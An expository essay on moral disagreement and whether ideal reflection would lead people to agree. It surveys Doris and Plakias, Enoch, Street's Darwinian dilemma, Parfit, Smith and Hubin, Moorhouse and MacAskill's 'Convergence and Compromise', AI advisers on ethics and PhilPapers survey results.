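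Cohen and Nisbett sent employers across the United States letters from an invented job applicant with a criminal record. In one version, the applicant had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted in a bar of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée and challenged him to step outside. In the other, he had stolen cars when his family needed money. Southern employers replied more sympathetically to the killer than northern employers did. The two groups treated the thief alike, so the southerners were not simply kinder to people with convictions.

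Doris and Plakias point out that neither group seems to be missing any facts. Northerners and southerners both know that the man is dead and what he said before the fight, and nothing suggests that one group is less rational or more biased than the other. The philosopher Richard Brandt reached a similar conclusion in 1954 about the Hopi of Arizona. Their basic moral attitudes differed from those of white Americans in ways he could not trace to different beliefs about facts.

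Doris and Plakias offer their case tentatively, and it has gaps. An employer can sympathise with a man who killed under provocation and still think he acted wrongly. A realist can also say that people who have never examined their moral beliefs systematically are not in favourable circumstances, however many facts they know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Cohen and Nisbett's evidence is not enough to show that the disagreement would survive reflective equilibrium done well. That seems right, but nobody has shown that the disagreement would disappear either. Philosophers also disagree about which influences distort moral belief. Some would discount the anger a southerner feels at an insult, while others think emotions can help people see what matters. Until they settle this, nobody can say with much confidence how much disagreement is due to error.

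*What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* disputes Cohen and Nisbett's account of where honour comes from, and argues that honour is a system of rules for competing for prestige. On this account, honour cultures differ even more deeply from liberal ones, which should strengthen Doris and Plakias's case against moral realism. But the paper also argues that the principles of honour are morally plausible in certain contexts, and that this supports moral pluralism rather than anti-realism. If pluralism is right, each culture may have noticed something true and given it too much weight.

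### Enoch's ten arguments

Enoch distinguishes ten arguments from disagreement, including Mackie's, and suspects that together they seem stronger than they are because people slide from one to another. Some are plainly bad. For instance, it may be arrogant to tell people from another culture that their deepest convictions are wrong, but that is a reason to be polite, not evidence about whether those convictions are wrong.

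Another argument depends on a premise about motivation rather than on moral disagreement. The premise is that a person ought to do something only if, under suitable conditions, she would be motivated to do it. If that is true and people's motives differ enough, no moral requirement applies to everyone. Harman accepted a premise of this kind and concluded that it is not true that Hitler ought not to have done what he did. Most people would sooner give up the premise than accept that conclusion, and realists have no reason to grant the premise.

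Some philosophers worry less about moral disagreement itself than about the lack of any way to resolve it. Physicists who disagree about a theory usually agree on which experimental result would settle the matter, but people who disagree about abortion have no comparable test. Enoch replies that people do have methods of moral argument, such as drawing analogies and imagining themselves on the other side, although he accepts that none is sure to persuade everyone. He also thinks physics looks more harmonious than it is, partly because nobody counts a creationist who rejects scientific method as a physicist. If the objection is that people disagree about methods, it assumes that disagreement counts against moral realism, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

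The argument that many philosophers find most troubling appeals to disagreements in which neither side has made a mistake in reasoning or overlooked evidence. Enoch asks how anyone could know that a disagreement was of this kind. Suppose two careful people do the same long calculation and get different results, and nobody can find a mistake in either's work. We would still conclude that at least one of them had made a mistake, because we already believe the calculation has only one right answer. Enoch thinks a realist may reason the same way about two thoughtful people who disagree about whether the state should ban a drug.

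This reply works for someone who already has good reason to be a realist. But we trust arithmetic partly because people who recheck their sums usually find the slip and agree, and moral philosophers have no similar record of resolving their disagreements. Enoch allows that someone with no prior view about realism should treat apparently faultless disagreement as some evidence against it, and that realists would have a stronger case if they could argue, as scientific realists do, that people's views are gradually converging because they are responding to the same truth.

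Enoch calls the argument about access to moral truth the most serious challenge to his kind of realism. If moral truths do not depend on what anyone thinks, it is hard to see why people's moral beliefs should match them. If nothing explains the match, people have little reason to think that their beliefs are true. This argument does not depend on disagreement, since it would be just as serious if everyone had the same moral beliefs. Disagreement matters here mainly because it rules out one easy answer, that moral truths are obvious to anyone who understands them.

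He adds that arguments from disagreement tend to undermine themselves. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether these arguments work, and neither side has made an obvious mistake. If that kind of disagreement shows that a question has no true answer, then the question of whether these arguments work has no true answer either.

The philosopher Sarah McGrath (2008) makes a more modest argument about knowledge. She holds that people do not know something if others deny it and they have no more reason to think that the others are mistaken than that they themselves are. On this principle, many people who are sure that eating meat is wrong, and many who are sure that it is not, do not know whether it is. There could still be a truth that people come to know later. If anything, the argument is a reason to keep thinking about the question before doing something irreversible.

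### Street's Darwinian dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, the American philosopher Sharon Street (2006) uses evidence from biology to question our access to moral truth. She starts from the claim that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. People nearly everywhere think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they have reason to help those who have helped them. Nobody thinks that being helped is a reason to harm the helper. Parents who cared more for strangers' children than for their own would have left fewer descendants. Chimpanzees seem to feel a simpler form of the inclination to return help, since they are inclined to help others that have groomed them or shared food with them.

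Street thinks that people inherited unreflective tendencies to feel that some things call for certain responses, rather than moral judgements such as "one ought to help those who help you". These tendencies then influenced the judgements people made. If humans had evolved to be more like lions, men might often have felt called upon to kill other men's offspring, and the mothers might not have held it against them. She admits that the details of this evolutionary account are speculative, and presents her argument as conditional on something like it being true.

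A realist then has to say how the influence of natural selection is related to moral truth. If there is no relation, natural selection has shaped people's moral beliefs in ways unrelated to whether they are true. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might reach Bermuda, but only by luck. Similarly, most of our moral beliefs would probably be false.

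The realist may say instead that our ancestors survived better because they could grasp moral truths. Street calls this the tracking account, and she objects that it is a scientific hypothesis with a better rival. On the rival account, a tendency to return favours spread because it led our ancestors to behave in ways that helped them reproduce, much like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. It would have helped them whether or not there was any truth about favours to grasp. This account is simpler because it does not need moral truths, and Street also thinks it is clearer and better explains why people make these judgements and not others.

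Street argues that people may not be able to correct for natural selection's influence on their moral beliefs by reflecting on them. She agrees that reflection has changed people's values a great deal, but people who reflect on a moral belief have to test it against their other moral beliefs, which natural selection has also influenced. She compares this to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools. If she is right, and natural selection is unrelated to moral truth, even ten thousand years of careful reflection might leave people no closer to the truth.

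Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, defends realism by considering two possibilities, that pleasure is usually good and that it is not. Natural selection led animals to enjoy things that helped them to reproduce, and it led people to think that what they enjoy is good. If pleasure is usually good, many of these beliefs are true, and not by accident, even though nobody's ancestors survived because they could detect goodness. The realist can therefore explain how evolution led people to true beliefs without relying on the tracking account. If pleasure is not usually good, many of our evaluative beliefs are badly wrong, and a realist should accept this unwelcome truth. *Darwin and Moral Realism* concludes that in either case the dilemma adds nothing to the worries about moral knowledge that realists already had.

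This reply shows that realism and evolution could be compatible, but not which of the two possibilities is true. Anyone who consults her conviction that pleasure is good to find out is relying on a belief that evolution would have given her in either case. Other realists defend the tracking account directly. Artiga (2015) argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections to it fail.

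Street argues against realism, and an anti-realist can accept everything she says about evolution. She describes an anti-realist view on which a person has a reason to do something if, in reflective equilibrium, they would judge that they had one. On that view, people could still discover something through a long reflection, but what each person discovered would depend on the values they started with.

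### Parfit on the youth of secular ethics

Parfit (1984) thought it was too early to conclude much from disagreement among moral philosophers. In *How both human history, and the history of ethics, may be just beginning*, the closing section of *Reasons and Persons*, he argued that religious belief had long held back moral reasoning and that open disbelief in God was recent. He thought systematic study of non-religious ethics had gathered pace only around 1960, which made it younger and less advanced than any of the sciences. Its practitioners could therefore reasonably have high hopes for it, even though they had not yet agreed.

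The strength of this argument depends on how soon one would expect agreement if there were a moral truth to find. Suppose someone initially gives a 50 percent chance that there is a discoverable moral truth, and is sure that philosophers would never agree if there were none. If she thinks they had only a 10 percent chance of agreeing by now given such a truth, their failure to agree should lower her confidence that it exists to about 47 percent. If she thinks they had an 80 percent chance, her confidence should fall to about 17 percent. Parfit's point is that the lower estimate of the chance of agreement is closer to correct. The longer people work on ethics without agreeing, the harder that estimate will be to defend.

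The claim that secular ethics is young may already be hard to maintain, because secular ethics is much older than 1960. Epicurus taught in Athens around 300 BC that the gods take no interest in how people behave, and he based his ethics on pleasure. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill defended utilitarianism without appealing to God's commands. Parfit acknowledged that a few non-believers, including David Hume and Sidgwick, had worked seriously on ethics in earlier centuries, but he emphasized how few they were. A handful of people over two thousand years may well have done less work on the subject than professional philosophers now do in a decade.

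But it is not clear why only non-believers should count. Kant believed in God, yet his test for maxims does not rely on God's commands, and Parfit later spent much of *On What Matters* trying to improve the test. If Kant and Parfit worked on the same subject, it is at least two centuries old, and Kantians and consequentialists have been arguing for most of that time.

The comparison with mathematics is also a problem for Parfit. Most mathematicians were religious too, and they already agreed about Euclid's proofs when their subject was young, so neither youth nor religion is enough to explain why a subject has not reached agreement. Parfit can answer that religions teach a great deal about killing and sex but very little about geometry. Still, mathematicians agree most firmly about what follows from given axioms, and moral philosophers already have some agreement of this kind. People who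 disagree about which of Arrhenius's conditions to reject can all accept his proof that no theory satisfies all of them.

The history of natural science is a better example for Parfit. Philosophers argued about motion for some two thousand years before the seventeenth century, and then within a few generations most of those who studied it came to agree. Someone in 1500 who concluded from this long disagreement that there were no facts about motion would have been wrong. But besides freedom from authority, seventeenth-century physicists had experiments and better measurements, which could reveal their mistakes. MacAskill's worry was that moral inquiry gets no such feedback. Philosophers who stop deferring to religion remove one obstacle to agreement, but this does not give them an equivalent of experiments.

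## Whether ideal reflection would lead people to the same view

Realists often blame moral disagreement on ignorance, bias or a lack of thought. People who knew every relevant fact, reasoned without bias or error and had unlimited time to think might all reach the same moral view, or they might go on disagreeing forever. Nobody can run this experiment, and the answer depends on what counts as good reflection and how far it can change the values people start with.

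Whether ideal reflection would lead people to the same view matters as much to anti-realists as to realists. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, suggests that an anti-realist can usually read "the correct moral view" as the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection. But if two anti-realists would end up with different preferences, they are aiming at different things, even if both say they want humanity to get the answer right.

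### What counts as ideal reflection

John Rawls made the method of reflective equilibrium famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts from her considered judgements, the moral judgements she makes confidently when she is calm, well informed and has nothing to gain. She then looks for principles that explain them. She might think that she must save a child drowning in front of her, but need not send money to save a child abroad. The principle that people must prevent serious harm when they can do so with little sacrifice fits her first judgement but not her second. She can give up the second judgement, or she can limit the principle to people nearby, but then she has to ask why distance should matter. She keeps adjusting her judgements and principles until they fit together. In the wide version of the method, which Norman Daniels developed, she also considers rival moral theories,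 the best arguments for them, and her beliefs about psychology and society.

Another person might follow the same method and reach a different equilibrium. Roderick Firth wanted to define moral terms in a way that ruled out such differences. In 1952 he described an ideal observer who knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine how everyone feels, has no personal interests or attachments, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. On Firth's account, an act is wrong if every ideal observer would disapprove of it, but not if only some would. He therefore needed his observers to agree, and it is not clear that they would. Two observers might care equally about everyone, but one might want the greatest total happiness while the other wanted happiness spread evenly.

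In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith claimed that a person has reason to do whatever a fully rational version of herself would want her to do. *Converging on values* (Hubin 1999) sets out Smith's three conditions for being fully rational: the agent has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. Deliberating correctly includes making one's desires more coherent and unified, much as in reflective equilibrium. Smith claimed that all fully rational agents would come to share at least some desires about what to do, whatever they had wanted to begin with. He also thought that if they would not, nobody has any reasons of this kind.

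Parfit made a similar claim about beliefs in the second volume of *On What Matters*. He thought people would have similar normative beliefs (beliefs about what they ought to do or have reason to do) if they all knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, thought carefully about the arguments and were free from distorting influences. Parfit believed that people can recognise some moral truths by intuition, and he accepted that this would be hard to defend if people in ideal conditions still disagreed deeply. His claim would be empty without a test for distorting influences that does not depend on whether people agree with him, and philosophers have not agreed on such a test.

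### The coherent villain

The standard challenge to all these accounts is a person who reflects perfectly but starts from monstrous values. Street discusses an ideally coherent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor, whose highest aim is to make other people suffer. He has no false beliefs, and his aims are consistent. He knows that his victims feel pain just as he does, which is why he tortures them. Street accepts that such a man would have reason to torture people, although she stresses that he would be very unlike any real human being.

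Parfit thought that a desire could be irrational even if it fitted with everything else a person wanted. His best-known example is a man with future-Tuesday indifference, who cares about his pleasures and pains in the normal way, except for those on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on any other day. Most people think he is irrational, although he has made no mistake about the facts. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, an online essay, uses this example to question the claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. If the man's indifference is irrational, Caligula's cruelty might be irrational too.

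Street defends the man. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a critical blog post, accepts her point that people who call him irrational may be reacting to a conflict between his earlier and later selves rather than to the indifference itself. This conflict arises in a version of the case where his preferences change at midnight, so that when Tuesday comes, he bitterly regrets having arranged an agonising operation for that day.

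A philosopher could ensure that ideal reflectors converge by declaring that nobody who wants others to suffer is fully rational. Hubin says this would be too easy to be worth doing. Parfit would not have considered it a trick, because he believed that what agony is like gives everyone a reason to want it to stop. But a philosopher who uses this belief to decide who counts as an ideal reflector cannot then treat ideal reflectors' agreement as evidence for the belief.

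Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raised a similar problem for Rawls's method in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010). They imagine a man who confidently judges that people are morally required to kill someone at random from time to time. He follows the method correctly and arrives at a coherent moral view that includes random killing. If any confident judgement can be a starting point, then people can use the method perfectly and still believe something absurd. If only reasonable judgements can be, then most of the important work is identifying them, and the method provides no way to do that. Its defenders can fairly reply that no method gets good results from bad starting judgements. But if the results depend on the starting judgements, it is hard to see why two people who start with different ones should reach the same view.

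### Hubin's objections to Smith

Hubin accepts that learning the facts can change even what people want for its own sake. A man who loves dangerous sports may lose his taste for them when he discovers that they frighten his family. But this happens because he already cares about his family, and the same news would not change a man who did not care.

The search for coherence can also change what people care about. Hubin imagines two people who care about their friends but not about strangers. They look for a relevant difference between friends and strangers, find none, and come to care about everyone. He sees no reason why the same process would lead a person who wants others to flourish and a person who wants them to suffer to agree. Both could make their desires perfectly systematic and still disagree as much as before.

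It is also unclear why a more systematic set of desires should be more rational. In one of Hubin's examples, someone wants to eat strawberries, raspberries and oranges, but not blackberries or tangerines. His desires would be more systematic if he wanted all the berries and none of the citrus fruit, but it is hard to say what mistake he would have corrected.

Smith needed convergence among all conceivable rational agents, so a single possible Caligula who wants suffering above everything else is enough to refute him. People planning a long reflection hope only for agreement among human beings, and perhaps no human being wants that. Hubin has two other objections that also apply to ordinary people.

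Reflection could make small disagreements larger. Suppose one voter wants slightly higher taxes on the rich than another does. After learning all the facts and thinking everything through, the first might want a radically equal society, while the second might want the state to leave the market alone.

The other objection is that one person's desires may not determine the outcome of her reflection. Hubin calls a set of desires an admissible successor to another if a person could get from the old set to the new one just by correcting her beliefs and deliberating without rational error. He thinks it almost certain that some sets of desires have more than one admissible successor. The mere addition paradox may be an example, since there is more than one way to resolve it. When a person's desires have several admissible successors, there is no fact about what her fully rational self would want.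 Two people with exactly the same desires could also reflect without error and end up disagreeing.

In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) now thinks his book gave the wrong account of how reason can criticise the things people want for their own sake, and that a better one may come from studying what it is to be an agent. His original optimism also rested partly on experience. In a passage quoted in Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, Smith pointed out that people already agree about a great deal, that argument has ended some bitter disputes, and that others may persist because people defer to authorities instead of thinking freely. Hubin's answer to this kind of evidence is that people might converge because they had similar desires to begin with, or because human beings like to agree with each other, and neither would show that reason favours the view they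 converge on. This should worry a realist, but it matters less to an anti-realist who only wants an answer that people can share.

### Moorhouse and MacAskill against WAM-convergence

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider what people in the future would actually come to believe and do in their essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI. They define WAM-convergence as widespread, accurate and motivating convergence, in which most people with power come to understand what makes the future good and are strongly motivated to pursue it. They think this is unlikely even without a catastrophe or early lock-in. In a summary of the essay, MacAskill writes that many people he talks to, including some with quite anti-realist views, expect something like WAM-convergence and think that even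 a world under a single ruler would have a good chance of turning out nearly as well as possible.

The argument assumes that only a narrow range of futures would be very good. MacAskill and Moorhouse defend this assumption in a companion essay, where they call a future mostly great if it is at least half as good as the best one humanity could feasibly achieve. The fewer futures are mostly great, the more details people have to agree on to reach one.

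People would also need the right motivation. Suppose Alice helps the poor and believes this is the best thing she can do. If she would carry on in the same way after learning that something else was better, she is motivated to do good only de re, meaning she cares about a particular thing that she believes is good. If she would switch to the better thing, she is motivated at least partly to do good de dicto, meaning she wants to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Some philosophers find this second motive unattractive, and most people would rather have a friend who visits them in hospital out of affection than one who has calculated that visiting is best. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that if the target is narrow, people would reach it only by an extraordinary coincidence unless some of them were aiming at it.

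Almost everyone values health, wealth and freedom, but this is weak evidence that people would agree after ideal reflection, because these things are useful for nearly any purpose. A hedonist, who thinks well-being consists in pleasure, and a preference theorist, who thinks it consists in getting what one wants, both favour curing malaria. With much better technology, the hedonist might want to create beings who feel constant bliss and have hardly any preferences, which the preference theorist might consider a disaster. Some present agreement also comes from social pressure. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890, after its president reported a revelation at a time of intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Moorhouse and MacAskill think past moral progress is also weak evidence of convergence, partly because people judge progress by the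 values they have ended up with.

People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot will still be near each other, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. A note in *Convergence and Compromise* models each person's reflection as a random walk on a plane. Each walker's expected distance from the start grows with the square root of time, and the expected distance between two walkers is √2 times as large. In this model, after a hundred times as much reflection, people would on average be ten times as far apart.

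This result assumes that nothing draws the walkers together. Suppose instead that each year of reflection first halves a person's distance from the moral truth and then moves her one unit in a random direction. If *D*² is her average squared distance from the truth in the long run, then *D*² = *D*²/4 + 1, so *D* is about 1.15. Everyone who reflects this way stays close to the truth without quite reaching it, however long they continue. The random walk therefore shows what would happen if reflection did not tend toward any particular view, and a realist will say that it tends toward the truth.

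### If moral realism is true

Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that people are more likely to converge if realism is true, but doubt that people would act on what they learned. If moral truths do not depend on what anyone wants, there is no particular reason for them to match what people want, and the correct view may seem alien to almost everyone. For example, the best future might contain nothing recognisably human.

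Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs motivate people by their nature. Internalists think they do, so that anyone who believes stealing is wrong is at least somewhat less inclined to steal. Externalists think a person could sincerely believe this and not care. If externalism is true, everyone might learn what morality requires and then ignore it, much as people who believe they ought to give more to charity often don't. If internalism is true, learning the truth would change what people want, but those who expected this might prefer not to find out. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest this may be why people dislike being lectured about charity.

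The argument about internalism seems weaker over a long period. To avoid an argument because of where it leads, a person has to suspect where it leads, and nearly everyone would find it difficult to keep avoiding it through centuries of public debate. It is also not obvious that the moral truth would be alien. Parfit thought that one of the clearest moral truths was that agony is bad, and hardly anyone finds that strange or unwelcome. The paper itself notes that on strong forms of realism, people might come to want what is best as they reflect.

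Greater wealth might make people more motivated to do good. Suppose that someone gets 100 × ln(*x*) units of satisfaction from spending *x* on herself and *y* units from spending *y* on doing good. An extra unit of money spent on herself is worth 100/*x*, which falls below 1 once *x* passes 100. If she has 100, she will spend it all on herself, but if she has a million, she will spend 999,900 on doing good. So even someone with a weak concern for others could spend most of a vast fortune on them. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this argument reasonable but limited. Some people might always want more for themselves, for example if they want to collect galaxies, and people who spend on ideals may have the wrong ideals. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6 percent of what their wealth would earn at a 5 percent return.

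### If moral realism is false

If realism is false, there may be nothing for people to converge on. Moorhouse and MacAskill concentrate on subjectivism, which in its simplest version holds that one outcome is better than another, relative to you, if and only if you prefer it. Accurate convergence would then mean that everyone came to share your present preferences. But you probably care much more about not starving yourself than about strangers not starving, and the strangers have the opposite priority.

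More careful subjectivists appeal to idealised values, meaning what a person would value after some improved process of reflection. People's idealised values might agree if there were one objectively correct way to reflect. But people usually become subjectivists because they distrust the idea of objective correctness, and a person who would rather reflect in some other way can ask why she should use the supposedly correct one. If each person can choose how to reflect, each has many choices to make, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call free parameters. These include what well-being is, what else matters, how to weigh one good against another, and whether each additional amount of a good adds as much value as the last. People also have to decide how to resolve their own inconsistencies, how much weight to give simple theories against strong intuitions, and how far to move from their current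 beliefs.

The more choices there are, the less likely two people are to agree on all of them. If there are ten, and two people have a 90 percent chance of agreeing on each, independently of the others, they would agree on all ten only about 35 percent of the time. Real choices are not independent, since someone who values simplicity in one place will probably value it in another, so the true figure could be higher. It could also be lower, because there may be far more than ten choices.

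Moorhouse and MacAskill ask us to imagine two people who have both become classical utilitarians, and so want as much happiness as possible. That is far more agreement than philosophers have reached, but the two could still want to build entirely different worlds, because they also have to decide which experiences are best and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. Suppose Ana thinks the best experience is the calm of a mind that wants nothing, while Ben thinks it is the thrill of having just solved a hard problem. Ana values a unit of energy used to produce calm at 100 and one used to produce the thrill of discovery at 5, and Ben does the opposite. If Ben fills a galaxy with delighted problem-solvers, Ana will think he has wasted 95 percent of its possible value.

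The size of the loss depends on the numbers, which are invented. If Ana had valued discovery at 90, she would hardly mind what Ben did. Moorhouse and MacAskill think large gaps are more likely, because they expect a few kinds of experience to produce far more value from the same resources than nearly all others.

A realist can say that Ana or Ben is wrong about which experience is better. For a subjectivist, nothing about the experiences themselves determines which is better. Parfit remarked that the pleasures of quenching a great thirst, listening to music and knowing that one's child is happy have no distinctive quality in common. Ana and Ben could perhaps agree to measure how strongly an experience attracts whoever has it, but that would not always match what people value. People also value sad films and exhausting exercise, and someone can find an experience very attractive without thinking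 it worth much.

Some readers objected that, after reflection, they would want other people, especially people like themselves, to get what those people wanted. If enough people felt this way, each might be satisfied with a future that contained many different ideals. The authors reply that long reflection would change everyone enormously, and they compare the objectors to a six-year-old who is certain that a classmate will be her best friend for ever. This is a good answer to people who care about others because they are similar, but a weaker one to a liberal who wants people to live as they choose whether or not they are like her.

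### Advice from superintelligent AI

Perhaps people would agree if they were advised by AI systems that reasoned much better than any human. Such systems could correct people's factual mistakes, find flaws in their arguments and think of new ones. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that even the greatest human philosophers may be like dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do philosophy at all. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it very likely that AI systems will one day reason about ethics better than people can. They also imagine each person running billions of simulations of how she might think after millions of years of reflection.

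They still doubt that this would produce agreement. An adviser could show Ana and Ben every fact about calm and discovery without changing which one each prefers. Many people would also limit what their advisers could question. Politicians today choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice rather than whether it is mistaken. Someone with firm religious or environmental beliefs might do the same with an AI system. Purely selfish people might all receive the same excellent account of what is morally best and have no interest in it.

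People might also refuse advice from their own future selves. Suppose you are about to buy your partner a birthday present, but you suspect that after countless years of reflection you would see no justification for favouring your partner over a stranger, and would want to spend the money differently. You would probably buy the present anyway. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), which Moorhouse and MacAskill cite, Joe Carlsmith calls a version of himself whose mind has grown almost beyond recognition Galaxy Joe. Carlsmith might reasonably wonder why he should do what Galaxy Joe wants.

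The creature could try to explain its reasons, but an argument that would persuade someone after a million years with a much larger mind may not persuade her in an afternoon with the mind she has. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. The comparison may be unfair, because the creature would have longer than an afternoon and could teach people gradually. A patient teacher might have helped the priest see why a stranger should not read his letters. But teachers also influence what their pupils value, so two people who learned from different AI systems might end up disagreeing more than before.

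### The case for expecting convergence

Some people expect convergence whether or not moral realism is true. The convergent morality thesis is the prediction that a sizeable fraction of possible minds, including ours, would have roughly the same idealised values. This could be true even if there were no moral facts.

The main evidence that reflection would lead people to the same view is that they already trust moral reflection. They expect it to lead them to views that their former selves could have come to accept, and they take a moral opinion more seriously when it comes from an intelligent person who has thought hard about the question. If they had to hand control of the universe to someone, many would care more about whether that person would try to work out what was right than about the person's current moral opinions. Few people feel this way about taste in food. These attitudes would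 make little sense if reflection changed each person's moral views at random.

Moral views might also converge because societies face similar problems. Octopuses and vertebrates independently evolved similar eyes for this reason, and social creatures may likewise arrive at similar moral rules. Imagine one society that ultimately wants as many paperclips as possible and another that wants staples. Both would probably forbid theft, since neither could run a factory without some security of property. But they would still want to fill the universe with different things, so agreement on rules like this one need not extend to ultimate goals.

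People's trust in reflection might also have a less encouraging explanation. Those who reflect together often share a culture, a set of methods and a wish to get along, and people from a society that had no contact with theirs might have reached different conclusions.

Many people hold the middle position that humans would converge with each other but not with aliens. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is less likely than it sounds, because what humans have in common seems too vague to pick out one kind of future. Convergence among humans would need a stronger cause, such as much better arguments for the correct view, or something in good experiences that leads whoever has them to believe that they are good. Either would probably affect aliens too. They still think people should mostly act as if there will be broad convergence, chiefly because their actions could achieve more if it is true,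 though this isn't evidence that it will happen.

The middle position seems more plausible if it concerns only simple moral judgements. Humans have similar nervous systems and depend on each other in similar ways, so reflection might well lead nearly all of them to condemn torture and slavery. It is much harder to see how these similarities would lead them to agree on whether to fill a galaxy with calm or with discovery, which is the kind of question the long reflection is meant to answer.

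### Under-defined values

Carlsmith doubts that each person would reach a definite view, as we have mostly assumed so far. A man who decides to do what his idealised self would want has to say which idealised self he means. One version of him might spend a thousand years reading alone, another might spend them among friends, and a third might become Galaxy Joe. If they disagree, he needs a standard for judging which of them reflected best, and they may disagree about that too. Carlsmith thinks that at some point the man may simply have to choose.

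Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays on anti-realism, calls values like these under-defined. A person with such values may reach different conclusions depending on how she reflects, and even on which arguments she hears first. If so, she cannot settle what to do merely by promising to follow whatever she would conclude after ideal reflection. But someone devoted to ending cruelty might keep that aim however she reflected, and only her views on more unusual questions would vary.

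Reflection might also lead people away from something they already care about. Wei Dai's post *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans have flaws that more time to think would not fix on its own, such as being easy to manipulate with flattery and plausible philosophy. One commenter replies that any reflection process is only a proxy for a person's true values. Proxies tend to fail when people pursue them too hard, as when a school that judges its teachers by exam results gets pupils who can do little except pass exams. The commenter's own example is a student who is sure she wants to be a doctor, trains for ten years and discovers in her first month at work that she hates it. A civilisation that filled the universe with happiness might make a similar mistake, and there might be nobody left to notice it.

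Another participant in the discussion answers that, for an anti-realist, the values a person reaches through a process she endorses are her true values, so the process cannot miss them. The commenter responds with a story about someone who has to find the prime factors of an enormous number. After a hundred years of careful work she has found only 2 and 7, and she guesses that what remains is prime. A friend tells her another divisor, and she sees at once that she was wrong. Then the friend hypnotises her, and she wakes up convinced that the factors are 2 and 2. She might have approved of listening to her friend both times, but only the first brought her closer to the answer.

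Someone in the discussion objects that a number has the same prime factors whatever anyone does, while an anti-realist may think that reflection partly creates the values it leads to. But an anti-realist can still accept the story's point that most people would not regard hypnosis as a way of discovering what they value, even if they felt completely certain afterwards. They want some changes of mind and not others. They may be unable to say in advance exactly which, so they can't simply write down an ideal process and promise to accept the result.

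In the same discussion, Ord said he saw Wei Dai's proposal and his own as parts of the same thing. He described moral improvement as a messy process that has gone on for thousands of years through philosophy, politics, religion and civil society, and he wanted it to continue. He thought there were probably better ways to do it, but he was wary of making it more formal because that could increase the risk of getting stuck.

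## What reflection and moral change have produced so far

Ord thinks moral improvement has been going on for thousands of years. Philosophers have argued about ethics for centuries, the public has changed its mind about divorce and homosexuality, and every country has outlawed slavery. None of this was a long reflection, but if careful thought tends to bring people into agreement, or closer to the truth, we should see some sign of that by now.

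What would count as a sign depends on what people hope to discover. An essay on the website Human Progress, like Parfit, treats moral philosophy as a young science. It cites Kant's 1790 claim that there would never be a Newton of the blade of grass, which Darwin arguably proved wrong within a century. It also cites a 1942 novel by Robert Heinlein in which a prosperous but aimless society sets up a "Great Research" into why the human race should go on at all. In both comparisons, the answer already exists and researchers have to find it, but people can also come to hold a new value in other ways.

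### Four ways to discover a value

People might discover a moral truth that had always held, as realists think happened when people came to see that slavery is wrong. This kind of discovery requires realism. A subjectivist can say only that Aristotle, who defended slavery, was wrong about his own idealised values.

People might also extend an old value to beings they had previously left out. In 1822 the British Parliament made it a crime to beat or ill-treat horses, cattle and sheep. Its members already thought it wrong to torment a human being for no reason, and they had only to accept that an animal's suffering matters too. An anti-realist can describe this as making one's values more consistent. (Consistency does not dictate the direction, since a person could also become more consistent by caring less about human suffering.)

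A third possibility is that people have an experience nobody has had before and find that they value it. In December 1968 the crew of Apollo 8 became the first people to see the whole Earth from a distance. They could have learned every fact about the view beforehand without knowing how much it would matter to them. If people one day alter their minds, they may have experiences that nobody alive can imagine, so philosophers today may be unable to work out everything that is valuable. A subjectivist can accept all of this, and realism is needed only for the further claim that such an experience would be valuable even if nobody who had it cared for it.

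Finally, people can invent values. Victorian gentlemen decided that sport was nobler when played without pay. In 1913 the Olympic authorities took back two gold medals from the American athlete Jim Thorpe because he had once been paid to play baseball. The Olympics now admit professionals, and few people think athletes should be ashamed of being paid. It seems unlikely that the Victorians found a truth about sport that everyone has since forgotten. An anti-realist may think that all values began as inventions, although some are much harder to give up. A realist will say that invented values matter only if they serve something already worth caring about, such as fairness.

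A realist, a subjectivist and someone who thinks people invent their values can often each describe the same historical change in their own terms. This makes moral change hard to use as evidence for realism, even when everyone agrees it was for the better.

### What professional philosophers believe

If reflection leads people to agree, professional philosophers should be among the first to show it. In 2020, David Bourget and David Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to take the PhilPapers survey, and 1,785 (23 percent) completed it. Of those who answered the question about metaethics, 62 percent accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26 percent anti-realism. Respondents were much more divided about which moral theory is correct. 37 percent supported virtue ethics, which starts from the character of a good person, 32 percent supported deontology and 31 percent supported consequentialism,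 with some choosing more than one.

To see how opinion had changed, Bourget and Chalmers compared similar departments in the two years and counted only people who chose a single answer.

| Answer | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 56.4% | 59.9% |
| Moral anti-realism | 27.7% | 25.8% |
| Deontology | 25.9% | 22.5% |
| Consequentialism | 23.6% | 21.3% |
| Virtue ethics | 18.2% | 18.2% |
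| Any other response about moral theory | 32.3% | 38.0% |

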